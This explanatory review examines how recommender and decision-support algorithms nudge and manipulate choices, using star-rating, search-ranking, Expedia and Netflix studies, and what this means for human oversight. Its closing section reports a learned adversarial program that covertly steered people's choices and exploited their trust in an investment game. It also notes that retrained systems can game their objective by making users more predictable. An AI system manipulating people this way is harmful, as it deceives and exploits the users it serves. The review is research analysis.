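# How Algorithms Nudge and Manipulate Human Choices, and What This Means for Human Oversight

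## Nudges, recommending algorithms and human oversight

Recommender systems select and order items for a user, such as web search results, social media posts or products on a shopping page. Decision-support systems give a score or a suggestion to a person who makes the final decision, often about someone else. For example, a police officer may read a risk score before deciding how much protection to offer a woman who has reported her partner, or a doctor may look at a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot. Human oversight means that the person making the final decision, called the overseer, monitors the algorithm's outputs and can reject or change them.

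Decades of research in psychology and economics show that the order, labels and starting point of a choice affect what people choose. Rankings and scores supply these things, so both kinds of software can influence a decision even though they leave it to a person. People usually expect the software's mistakes to do only limited harm because a person makes the final choice, but that depends on how far the software steers its users and whether they can still correct it while under its influence.

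### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person, including their order, labels and framing, and what happens if the person does nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which opens with the example of a cafeteria. If the manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, more customers take fruit, even though the cake is still available at the same price. Thaler and Sunstein called a feature like this a nudge if it shifts behaviour predictably, forbids nothing, leaves economic incentives roughly unchanged, and takes little effort or money to avoid. Taxing the cake or locking it away is therefore not a nudge. The manager cannot stay neutral, because the food has to be placed in some order.

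A ranking influences choices as a cafeteria counter does, through the order in which it presents the options. The legal scholar Karen Yeung observed in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) that a person who searches the web is free to open any of several hundred thousand results, but in practice visits only those on the first page or two.

A score works differently, through anchoring, in which the first number or category people see pulls their later judgements towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who started from a figure of 10 per cent, and 45 per cent among those who started from 65. Some pull towards a risk score is reasonable because, unlike those starting figures, it usually provides some evidence. But the overseer feels the same pull when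 the score is wrong.

Among nudges, a suggested answer is most like a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues compared nine techniques in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021) and found that defaults were the strongest. They cite research on organ donation in Europe, where registration rates were nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that enrol people automatically. Defaults work partly through inertia and partly because, as Bruns, Fillon and colleagues note in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), people read them as implicit recommendations. Both explanations apply to a form with the diagnosis or risk level already filled in, though there the recommendation is explicit.

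Recommending algorithms do not fit the definition of a nudge perfectly. If a police force demands written reasons whenever an officer departs from the score, or blames officers for a bad outcome only if they overrode it, departing from the score brings extra work or risk, which makes the score stronger than a nudge.

### Hypernudges

Placing fruit in front of cake nudges every customer in the same way, all week. Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudging by algorithms that personalise the choice architecture and keep adjusting it from data. Yeung explained the idea by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which forces the driver to do anything. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver, using live data about that car and the traffic around it, and suggests a new one if the driver ignores an instruction.

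Personalisation means the options people see depend on data about them. Updating means the system readjusts as they respond and as patterns appear across the whole population of users. The same data also flow back to the designer for other purposes. Yeung adds that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once. Yeung concluded that hypernudges are extremely powerful, but based this on how the systems work and who controls them, not on measurements of how much they change behaviour.

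The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, replied that a hypernudge is a system of ordinary nudges, which change over time and in response to feedback, rather than a type of nudge. Personalisation does not require big data. Researchers used a short script and a standard messaging system to text American high school students about their financial aid applications, with different messages for students who had not begun, were halfway through or had finished. According to Mills, Google Maps differs in how quickly its nudges change and how many data streams lie behind each change.

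This locates the problem better than Yeung's adjectives do. Once a driver has taken a speed hump fast, it has no further effect. Someone who declines to register as an organ donor is not then asked, to use Mills's example, to donate just the kidneys. But a person who ignores a navigation instruction gets another, and a person who skips a video is shown another, until they give in or leave the service. Each refusal takes little effort, but together they may take a lot, and leaving a social network also means leaving the people on it.

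Mills also doubts that explanations would help much. Real feeds rank posts using many factors, but a simple one might use the score Ax + By + Cz, where x is the number of likes, y is how recent the post is, z is its similarity to what the user has read before, and the user sets the weights A, B and C. Even then, the user would not know how the platform calculates similarity, or why it counts these three factors and not others.

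If Mills is right, researchers can study a hypernudge with ordinary experiments, one nudge at a time. But a trial of one nudge is poor evidence about the hundredth nudge from a system that has learned from the previous ninety-nine.

### When a nudge becomes manipulation

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where nudging turns into manipulation. Sunstein has proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in their 2019 work on online manipulation, define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how they decide. The two accounts can differ on a pension form that has a box already ticked and a sentence saying so. The form isn't manipulative on the second account because it hides nothing, but it may be on Sunstein's if it works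 through inertia.

Manipulation can be defined as influence that works by hiding itself or exploiting a weakness in how a person decides, rather than by giving reasons. By this definition, a fake countdown clock on a booking site is manipulation, but a calorie label is a non-manipulative nudge because it gives the diner a reason.

Yeung separates two complaints that critics tend to treat as one. The first concerns motive, as when critics accused Facebook of manipulating people without telling them after it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to find out whether emotions spread from person to person. The second is that when a nudge deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning, even with a good motive, it treats them as someone not worth reasoning with.

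No experiment can measure disrespect. Experiments can establish whether people noticed the influence, whether it served them, and whether it survived disclosure.

Whether a person noticed a nudge is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask, although someone who noticed it may still misjudge its effect. Researchers need a standard outside the choice itself, such as the better product or the correct diagnosis, to judge whether the influence served the person. When decision-support software nudges an overseer, the interests at stake are mostly those of the patient or defendant, not the overseer.

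Researchers test disclosure by telling people about a nudge and checking whether it still works. Bruns and colleagues pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that people who knew about the nudge followed it somewhat more often, contrary to the philosopher Luc Bovens's suggestion that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the studies that also had a group without any nudge, so the safer conclusion is that disclosure did not weaken the effect. Defaults made up 88 per cent of the comparisons, so the analysis provides decent evidence about defaults but hardly any about rankings. Only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or a website.

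When a nudge still works after people are told about it, the result is also ambiguous. They may follow it because they agree with it, which would weaken the charge of manipulation, or the warning may not protect them. An experimenter can tell the two apart by nudging people toward a worse option and checking whether those who were told about the nudge still choose it.

### How much nudges change behaviour

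There is a serious case that most nudges barely work, which would make all this matter less. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and, in the corrected version of their analysis, found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If both groups follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means that the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about two-thirds of the other group.

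Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the same data. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, as one would expect if studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. They judged the bias moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several statistical models of how results go missing, the mean effect fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) argued the position stated in the title of their reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

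The results for each type of nudge matter more here than the overall average. For nudges that supply information, the average fell from 0.25 to zero. For reminders and similar help, it fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults and the arrangement of options, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this category undecided. Rankings and suggested answers belong to it.

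Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, disputes the correction, whose models assume that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. According to the reanalysis, the data would fit equally well if most nudges had almost no effect and a minority had a large one. Its own method, which uses only positive results, estimates their average effect at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Maier and colleagues had also noted that effects varied and that some nudges might work, though their title does not convey this.

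The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided guessing about missing studies by comparing the trials of two government nudge units with trials in academic journals. The average nudge moved behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the government trials, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and decision-making. DellaVigna and Linos attributed a large share of the gap to publication bias, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Bad News For Nudges*. Their sample excluded changes to defaults, which are the strongest technique. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that an average over such different studies has no clear meaning.

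Larger syntheses have not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes one that covers 14 meta-analyses and about 30 million participants. Its average effect of 0.27 drops to almost exactly zero after a correction for small studies, though that correction may be too strong. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered incentives and training as well as nudges and found an effect of 0.063 after correction.

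The dispute gives little support to the general claim that nudges are powerful, and none to the assumption that a particular ranking or score has a weak effect, so somebody has to measure each system. Even a small effect can involve many people on a large platform, where 1.4 percentage points of ten million users is 140,000 people.

### What happens to the overseer

Research on nudges is mostly about people choosing for themselves, whereas overseers make decisions about others after seeing an algorithm's output. Researchers describe three ways overseers can go wrong.

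Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when one has other evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence is following an algorithm's advice when it agrees with one's existing beliefs and ignoring it otherwise.

The same person can both avoid algorithms and rely on them too much. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who earned money for correct answers preferred human help, even when an AI was more accurate. The preference disappeared when participants started with a sum of money and lost some for each mistake. The team also reports that when an AI expresses high confidence, people grow more confident in the decisions they reach with it, including wrong ones. Whether people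 rely on an algorithm or avoid it seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

The worry about human oversight can be put as an argument in four steps.

1. Oversight protects people only if the overseer can reach a judgement that does not simply come from the algorithm.
2. In ordinary use the overseer sees the output before that judgement is complete, and the output acts as an anchor or a default.
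3. The overseer's judgement therefore moves towards the output, including in cases where the output is wrong.
4. So the overseer's errors tend to fall in the same cases as the algorithm's, and the overseer misses mistakes that someone working alone would have caught.

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on step 3. Take a yes-or-no decision. Let e be the share of cases in which the algorithm is wrong, a the chance that the overseer accepts a wrong output, and o the chance that the overseer overrides a right one. The share of wrong final decisions is then

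e × a + (1 − e) × o.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm errs in 10 per cent of cases and the overseer wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 6.5 per cent if the overseer accepts a fifth of the wrong outputs, but 12.5 per cent if the overseer accepts four-fifths of them. Compared with letting the algorithm decide alone, oversight reduces errors in the first case and increases them in the second.

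Automation bias raises a, and algorithm aversion raises o. Under selective adherence, both depend on the overseer's prior beliefs, for instance about the group to which a defendant belongs, so the averages can look acceptable while the errors fall mostly on some people. The formula also shows why a high rate of agreement is not enough to judge whether oversight is working. An overseer who accepts 95 per cent of outputs may not be checking them, or the algorithm may be right 95 per cent of the time.

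Many people who work with these systems would dispute step 2. Unlike shoppers scrolling through a list, judges and doctors have professional training and a duty to check what the software recommends. In the European Union, the law on high-risk AI systems now supports that duty. Professionals also often have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's manner or the victim's account, and they may dislike being told what to do by a machine. And if the average nudge is as weak as Maier and colleagues think, there is little reason to expect a number on a screen to outweigh ten years of practice.

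This is a good objection, but research on nudges only partly supports it. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, so an overseer with a firm view of the case should be hard to sway. But the same research found that susceptibility did not depend on whether people decided automatically or after deliberation, so telling officials to think carefully may not protect them. A duty to check also does not give officials time to check, and the software has the most influence when the overseer has no firm view.

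Only evidence can settle this disagreement. The relevant studies compare how professionals judge similar cases with and without the algorithm's output, and they include some outputs that the researchers know are wrong.

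## Ratings, rankings and search results

Online shops and streaming services are good places to test whether people follow a wrong output, because researchers can falsify a star rating without endangering anyone. But taste has no correct answer to check against. If a user enjoys a film that a system predicted they would enjoy, the prediction may have been accurate, or it may have made them like the film more. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the researchers behind many of the experiments, argues that recommendations shape preferences as well as reflecting them.

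### Falsified star ratings

Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt and two colleagues described three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences* (2013). In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Before rating it, most of them read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers. A control group saw no prediction.

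People who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 stars before the episode gave it an average of 3.48 stars, while those who saw a prediction of 1.5 gave it 2.78. The control group's average was 3.22.

Some participants saw the predicted rating only after the episode had finished, and it moved their own ratings about as much as seeing it beforehand. It could no longer have affected how much they enjoyed the episode, so it probably changed only what they reported. The researchers also told some participants that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. For them, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance with about 30 people in each group. Viewers therefore seem to have given the prediction more weight when they trusted its source, rather than simply drifting towards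 whatever number they saw first. Relying on a trusted prediction is sensible before watching a show, but rather odd afterwards, when viewers have their own experience to judge by.

In the second experiment, a working recommender system picked a show that the participant had not seen. The researchers displayed either the system's true prediction of the participant's rating or one that was 1.5 stars too high or too low. Ratings were about half a star higher after the inflated predictions than after the deflated ones. In the third experiment, 61 people rated 40 jokes, and the researchers altered the predictions for 30 of the jokes by between 0.5 and 1.5 stars. Ratings moved in the same direction as the altered predictions, by about 0.35 stars for each star of change.

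That last figure has become the standard summary. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) gives it for films, television, songs and jokes alike. The two television experiments of 2013 suggest a smaller effect. High and low predictions differed by three stars in both, and the change in viewers' ratings works out at 0.23 stars per star of difference in the first and 0.17 in the second. Individuals also varied a lot, and in the joke experiment a few people's ratings moved away from the prediction.

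A rating costs nothing to give, so the team next asked participants how much they would pay for digital songs, up to 99 cents each (*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, 2018). In the first experiment, the star ratings shown were random, but participants believed the system had calculated them from their past preferences. Each extra star raised the price they would pay by 12 to 17 per cent, according to the researchers' own account, reposted by Low (2018). The later review puts the effect at almost 20 per cent.

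Paying more for a song with more stars is reasonable for someone who hasn't heard it and thinks the stars are informative. That justification is weaker in the third experiment, where everyone had to listen to a sample before naming a price and the effect remained. But people may still be unsure after a sample whether they will enjoy the song on repeated listening, so I would not call the whole effect a mistake.

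Changing how predicted ratings are displayed reduces the bias only a little. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven designs and found that graphics biased people's ratings less than numbers did, but no design removed the bias. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings produced no detectable bias in what people later said about the items. A list of suggestions therefore has a different effect from a score, such as the one Spanish police officers see when they assess domestic violence. Nearly all of these studies measured people's responses immediately, so little is known about whether the bias lasts even a day.

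### How shifted ratings train the next system

A star rating is both an opinion and training data. The system displays a predicted rating, the user watches the film and rates it, and the next version of the system learns from that rating. Developers usually assume that the rating depends only on the film. Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for cases where the displayed prediction also influences the rating.

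As a simplified example of this pollution, suppose a user would give each of a series of similar films 3 stars if left alone, but the displayed prediction pulls each rating 35 per cent of the way towards itself. The system mistakenly displays 4, so the user reports 3.35. The measured error is 0.65 stars, although the true error is 1 star, so the system looks more accurate than it is. If the system then uses the latest rating as its next prediction, it displays 3.35, the user reports 3.12, and the error soon fades.

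So the loop does not run away by itself. It is different if a company adds a star to every prediction to increase sales. The inflated ratings raise the underlying predictions, and the company adds another star on top. If t is the rating the user would give alone, k is the strength of the pull and b is the inflation, ratings settle at

t + kb / (1 − k).

With the numbers above, that is 3.54 stars, compared with 3.35 after a single inflated prediction. Real systems also learn from many users, so one person's shifted rating can change the predictions for others with similar tastes.

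Even when ratings are honest, the data have another gap, because people rate what they chose to watch, and they choose largely from what the system showed them. A film that the system never shows collects few ratings, so the system has little data for predicting who would like it.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting biased ratings afterwards by algorithm is "very problematic", most likely because anchoring affects different users and items so differently. It would be better to ask users for their opinion before showing them a prediction. Their opinion would be useful, since *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

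Many services learn from clicks and viewing time instead of stars, which makes the problem harder to see. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that, when an algorithm keeps retraining, an observer cannot easily tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that improve its score. If training rewards accurate prediction, a system can improve its score by making its users more predictable. The anchoring experiments show only that a number can move a stated opinion within a single session. They did not test whether a service can make people more predictable or change their tastes over years.

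### Hotel rankings on Expedia

Most recommendations appear as an ordered list, and the effect of the order on people's choices is hard to measure because good rankings put what people want at the top. If the first hotel on a travel site gets the most bookings, it might have done so in any position.

Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from the travel site Expedia in which about a third of the searches had returned hotels in random order. Expedia runs such searches to train its ranking algorithm without the bias of the existing order, even though they generally lead to fewer bookings. Ursu kept 4.5 million of the 9.9 million observations after removing, among other things, pricing errors.

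Even when hotels were listed in random order, those near the top got more clicks and more bookings. But among people who had clicked on a hotel, the chance of booking did not depend on its position. Suppose 100 people click on the first hotel and 50 on the tenth, and a tenth of each group books. The first hotel gets ten bookings and the tenth gets five, because its higher position led more people to look at it, without changing what they thought of it.

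Ursu put the average effect of position at $1.92, lower than estimates from data without random ordering. Ordinary rankings tend to place more appealing hotels higher, so studies of them can mistake a hotel's appeal for an effect of its position. Ursu also used offers that hide the hotel's name, which push the hotels below them down a place. The comparison suggested that a high position mainly saves people effort, and that they do not take it as a sign of quality.

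Film recommendations seem to work differently. In a field experiment, researchers randomised which films the website MovieLens recommended. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure alone would explain, because they changed what users believed about the films. I suspect the difference lies in how much people can check before they choose. A hotel page shows the price, photographs and reviews, but nobody can really inspect a film without watching it.

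The Expedia result is partly reassuring, because people who look at an option still judge it for themselves. In a 2026 experiment on buying books, sponsored placement also had only a weak effect. But people can't judge options they never open, and they may not notice how much they lose from a worse ranking. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) found that for each extra dollar of estimated gain from a better algorithm, people were willing to pay only 15 cents more for it. This is a problem for proposals to protect users by letting them choose their own ranking.

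### Search results and votes

When people look up an unfamiliar politician, the order of the search results could shape the evidence they use to form a view, because they have to learn about the politician from the pages themselves. People choosing a hotel, by contrast, can judge the page they have opened against their own needs.

Epstein and Robertson, in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), tested whether the order of search results changes voters' preferences. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, and then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. All participants had access to the same results, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the rival first, and a control group saw a mixture. Participants then stated their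 preferences again.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each, and the fourth involved 2,100 people recruited online from across the United States. All four used an Australian election, which Americans were likely to know very little about. The fifth involved 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 general election, before they had voted.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. This figure is the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. If 100 undecided voters start out evenly split, a 20 per cent increase means that ten of them change sides, which makes the split 60 to 40 and gives the favoured candidate a 20-point lead.

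In the large American experiment, only 8.6 per cent of participants recognised the bias, according to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all* (2024), a close replication by Epstein's group. In other experiments, the researchers disguised the bias, for instance by placing a page that favoured the other candidate near the top, and were able to reduce awareness to zero.

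The people who did notice shifted further, on average, than those who did not. Participants were not randomly assigned to notice, however, so the difference may have another cause. Someone who reads more of the results has more chance both to spot the slant and to absorb it. A better test is to warn people at random. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, did this with 3,600 people from 39 countries. Preferences shifted by 39.0 per cent without a warning, 22.1 per cent with a warning about the bias and 13.8 per cent with a more detailed warning. Only alternating the results between the candidates' pages eliminated the shift.

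Warnings therefore worked better here than the earlier research on defaults would suggest. They also led people to click more on results further down and spend more time on them. That fits the Expedia finding that position mattered because it determined what people looked at.

Independent evidence supports the same explanation. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws and colleagues gave people with mild opinions on debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. The degree of bias made no difference to how much their attitudes changed. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to adopt the majority view among the pages they had examined. If that is right, a biased ranking has little influence on people who read widely, and much more on those who open only a few pages.

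Epstein's group has extended the work to other formats. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024) varied the order of YouTube videos about two Australian candidates and found a 51.5 per cent increase in support for the favoured one. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) tested biased answer boxes and a simulation of the voice assistant Alexa. These studies make it harder to dismiss the original result as a fluke, but they share its basic set-up and so are open to the same main objection.

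The objection is that one search in a laboratory is a poor model of an election campaign. Most participants started out knowing almost nothing about the candidates, got nearly all their information from one source, and stated a preference minutes later. Real voters hear from friends, newspapers and the other side's advertisements for months, and usually already favor a party. The Indian experiment partly answers this objection because its participants were voters in an ongoing election. It does not show how long the shift in their preferences lasted, or whether the rest of the campaign reversed it.

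Epstein has argued that laboratory experiments could understate the effect. A paper submitted with *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, attributes the effect's power to daily conditioning. It argues that people learn to trust whatever comes first because they run thousands of simple searches where the first result is correct. This is plausible for a familiar search engine, but the experiments above do not measure it.

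Even the lower figure could be enough to settle a close race. Suppose 10 per cent of an electorate is undecided, evenly split, and uses the same biased search engine. A 20 per cent increase in one candidate's support among these voters would produce a lead of two points across the whole electorate. The lead would be that large only if every undecided voter saw the biased results, nothing offset them, and the shift lasted until polling day. I think the experiments establish that rankings can sway people who know little about a subject, but they do not support a forecast of how many votes a search company could shift.

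### Open and covert recommendations

*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) compared hidden influence with open recommendations. Which was more effective depended on whether people were choosing political candidates or dating partners.

Participants began with a fake personality test. Everyone received the same vaguely worded report, and most rated it as moderately to highly accurate, which made the algorithm that had supposedly written it look credible. They then saw photographs of eight invented people and said how willing they would be to vote for them or, in the dating version, to message them. In the open condition, four of the photographs carried a badge claiming compatibility of more than 90 per cent. In the covert condition, the researchers had already shown participants four of the faces several times among other photographs, because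 familiarity tends to make people like things more.

In the first experiment, with 441 people, the badge increased willingness to vote for a candidate (d = 0.56). In the second, with 218 people, the average was 4.45 with familiarity and 4.34 without it on a nine-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the third, which had 280 people and was about dating, familiarity had a significant effect but the badge did not.

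But the third experiment cannot support much of a contrast, because the estimated effect was the same size, d = 0.24, for both kinds of influence. One happened to pass the test of significance and the other happened to miss it. The fourth experiment is better evidence. It assigned 400 people to all four combinations:

| | Open badge | Repeated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Dating partners | 0.21 | 0.41 |

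The numbers are effect sizes (d). A statistical test of the whole pattern was significant, so the kind of influence that worked best seemed to depend on the decision. Agudo and Matute speculate that people see voting as more objective, so an algorithm might provide useful information about it, and see attraction as a matter of personal taste.

I would not rely heavily on the explanation, because participants judged strangers by their faces, in most of the experiments for two seconds each, and nothing depended on their answers. Agudo and Matute accept that their algorithm probably could not persuade a committed left-winger to vote for the right. Calling the repetition "covert" also needs some care, since they hid only its purpose. The open badge was deceptive too, because people could see the recommendation but had no way of knowing that it had no basis. Making an influence visible therefore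 does not by itself make it honest.

### What recommendations change on Netflix

Netflix viewing data give some idea of how much recommendations matter on a service that people use every evening, which experiments with invented politicians cannot measure. Recommendations account for 80 per cent of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). That figure counts where viewing started, though, so it includes some programmes that people would otherwise have found by searching.

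Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how worse recommendations would affect engagement on Netflix. They built a statistical model from the viewing of two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. In the paper's June 2026 revision, they estimated that replacing the current system with random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 per cent. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12 per cent, and returning to matrix factorisation, the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier, would reduce it by only 4 per cent.

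Four-fifths of viewing starts from a recommendation, but by this estimate most viewing would continue even if Netflix chose its recommendations at random. People who sit down to watch television usually watch something. Recommendations have a larger effect on which title they watch. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they will watch it, although for most titles that chance is tiny to begin with.

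Zielnicki and colleagues also come close to answering whether recommendations reveal tastes or change behaviour. They compared a user who receives a recommendation with an average user who does not, and divided the difference in their chances of watching the title into three parts. Of this difference, 51.3 per cent arises because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 6.8 per cent is the effect the recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 41.9 per cent arises because recommendations have a stronger effect on the people the system picks than on average users.

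On these figures, nearly half of the difference comes from the recommendation itself, and most of that depends on a good match with the user. The system therefore has limited power to get people to watch things that don't suit them. Experiments that use random recommendations, like some of those on ratings and prices, also need careful interpretation, because they leave out the matching that seems to give real recommendations much of their effect.

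The estimates depend on the assumption that, once the model accounts for the data the system had about a user, the remaining variation in what the system displayed was as good as random. The team checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent, and its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what they did. Most of the team worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and outsiders cannot easily rerun the analysis. The study also measures viewing and makes no precise claims about how much users benefit. A person who watches more because of a well-chosen recommendation may be better entertained, or may have watched longer than they intended.

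## A program trained to steer laboratory choices

The researchers who falsely raised star ratings or put one candidate's pages first in search results decided in advance how to influence people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had a program learn how to do it instead. They gave the program a goal, such as getting people to press the left button, and it learned how to reach that goal from records of human choices, without being given a theory of how people go wrong.

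### How the program learned

The team first built a simulated person using a recurrent neural network, a program that carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next. They trained it on records of real people doing a task, and it learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results.

They then used the simulated person to train a steering program, which the paper calls the adversary, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. In the simplest task, the program decided when a choice would earn a reward, and it scored a point whenever the simulated person picked the target. Over many practice games, it learned which rewards brought in the most points, and when.

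Finally, the researchers tried the steering program on new people. The network updated its summary after each choice a person made, and the steering program used that summary to set the next payment.

### Two buttons with 25 rewards each

Participants made 100 choices between two square buttons on a screen. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had not. Before each turn, the program set whether each button would pay, so both, one or neither could. Participants saw the result only for the button they pressed.

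The program could not assign all the rewards to the target button, because it had to assign exactly 25 to each button over the 100 turns. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the simulated person to data from 484 people and tested the program on 157 others. Those 157 chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected of people with no reason to prefer either button.

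The program could do this because a reward counts towards the 25 even if it is assigned to a button that nobody presses. In one simulated run, the program rewarded the target repeatedly at the start. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the program assigned the other button's rewards to turns when the person would probably not press it. It also began to reward the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without much weakening the habit. When the simulated person chose the other button, the program briefly rewarded the target more often.

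In another run, when the simulated person tried the other button and got no reward, they tended to return to the target on the next turn. The program put the other button's rewards on exactly those next turns.

Suppose a participant presses the target button 70 times and the other button 30 times, collecting 20 of the target's 25 rewards but only 4 of the other button's 25. They have then been rewarded on 29 per cent of their target presses and 13 per cent of their presses on the other button. The target looks more than twice as good to them, although both buttons have the same number of rewards.

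Participants who preferred the target therefore drew a sensible conclusion from evidence that the program had arranged for them to see. Steering them this way still counts as manipulation, because it worked only while the arrangement stayed hidden.

### Inducing mistakes and taking money

The second task tested whether people could hold back a response. Participants saw 350 shapes and were told to press the space bar for the common ones and do nothing for the rare ones, which made up 10 per cent. The program controlled only the order of the shapes and did not react to individuals, so it had to find an order that would lead people in general to make mistakes.

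The 139 people tested made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People make more mistakes on the rare shapes as the task goes on, and the program moved more of those shapes towards the end. It did not bunch them all together, which would probably have made people more alert. About two extra errors in 350 turns is a small effect, though the program could only change the order of the shapes.

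The third task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program chose how much of the tripled sum to return. One version of the program learned to maximise its own earnings, and 209 people played against it. Another, which 155 people played against, learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

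The table shows approximate average results over the whole game. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) gives the program's earnings and the joint totals, and the other columns follow from those figures and the rules of the game.

| Program's strategy | Program earned | Person earned | Person invested, out of 200 | Share of tripled money returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
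| Selfish | 270 | 145 | 108 | 16% |
| Fair | 230 | 240 | 135 | 43% |
| Random | 190 | 260 | 125 | 49% |

People who played against the selfish program ended up with about 145 units, but would have kept 200 if they had never invested. The program built trust with generous repayments in the early rounds, especially when someone invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. People invested modestly less than they did under random play, but the program earned more because it returned far less. The experiment did not include a program that kept everything from the start, so it is hard to say how much the early generosity added to the program's earnings.

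The same method can serve a more decent goal. The fair version produced the largest joint earnings and split them almost equally between the person and the program. But the people who played against it earned slightly less than those who faced random repayments, because fairness here meant matching the person's earnings to the program's, not maximizing them.

### Quantitative models against psychological intuition

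Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-button task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They use "choice engineering" to mean shaping behaviour with quantitative models that predict how much each factor will affect a choice. They describe choice architecture as relying on qualitative principles, such as the idea that first impressions last, so a choice architect might put all the target button's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end.

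Dan and Loewenstein compared the approaches on a simulated learner that followed a standard formula called Q-learning. The learner chose the target 55 per cent of the time under the architect's schedule, 64 per cent under a fixed schedule optimised for the correct formula, and 53 per cent under one optimised for a different model of choice. A schedule optimised for a precise but wrong model can therefore do worse than one based on common sense.

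To find out what works on people, the organisers announced a competition with the same rule of 25 rewards per button. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule or a program that responded to each participant's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

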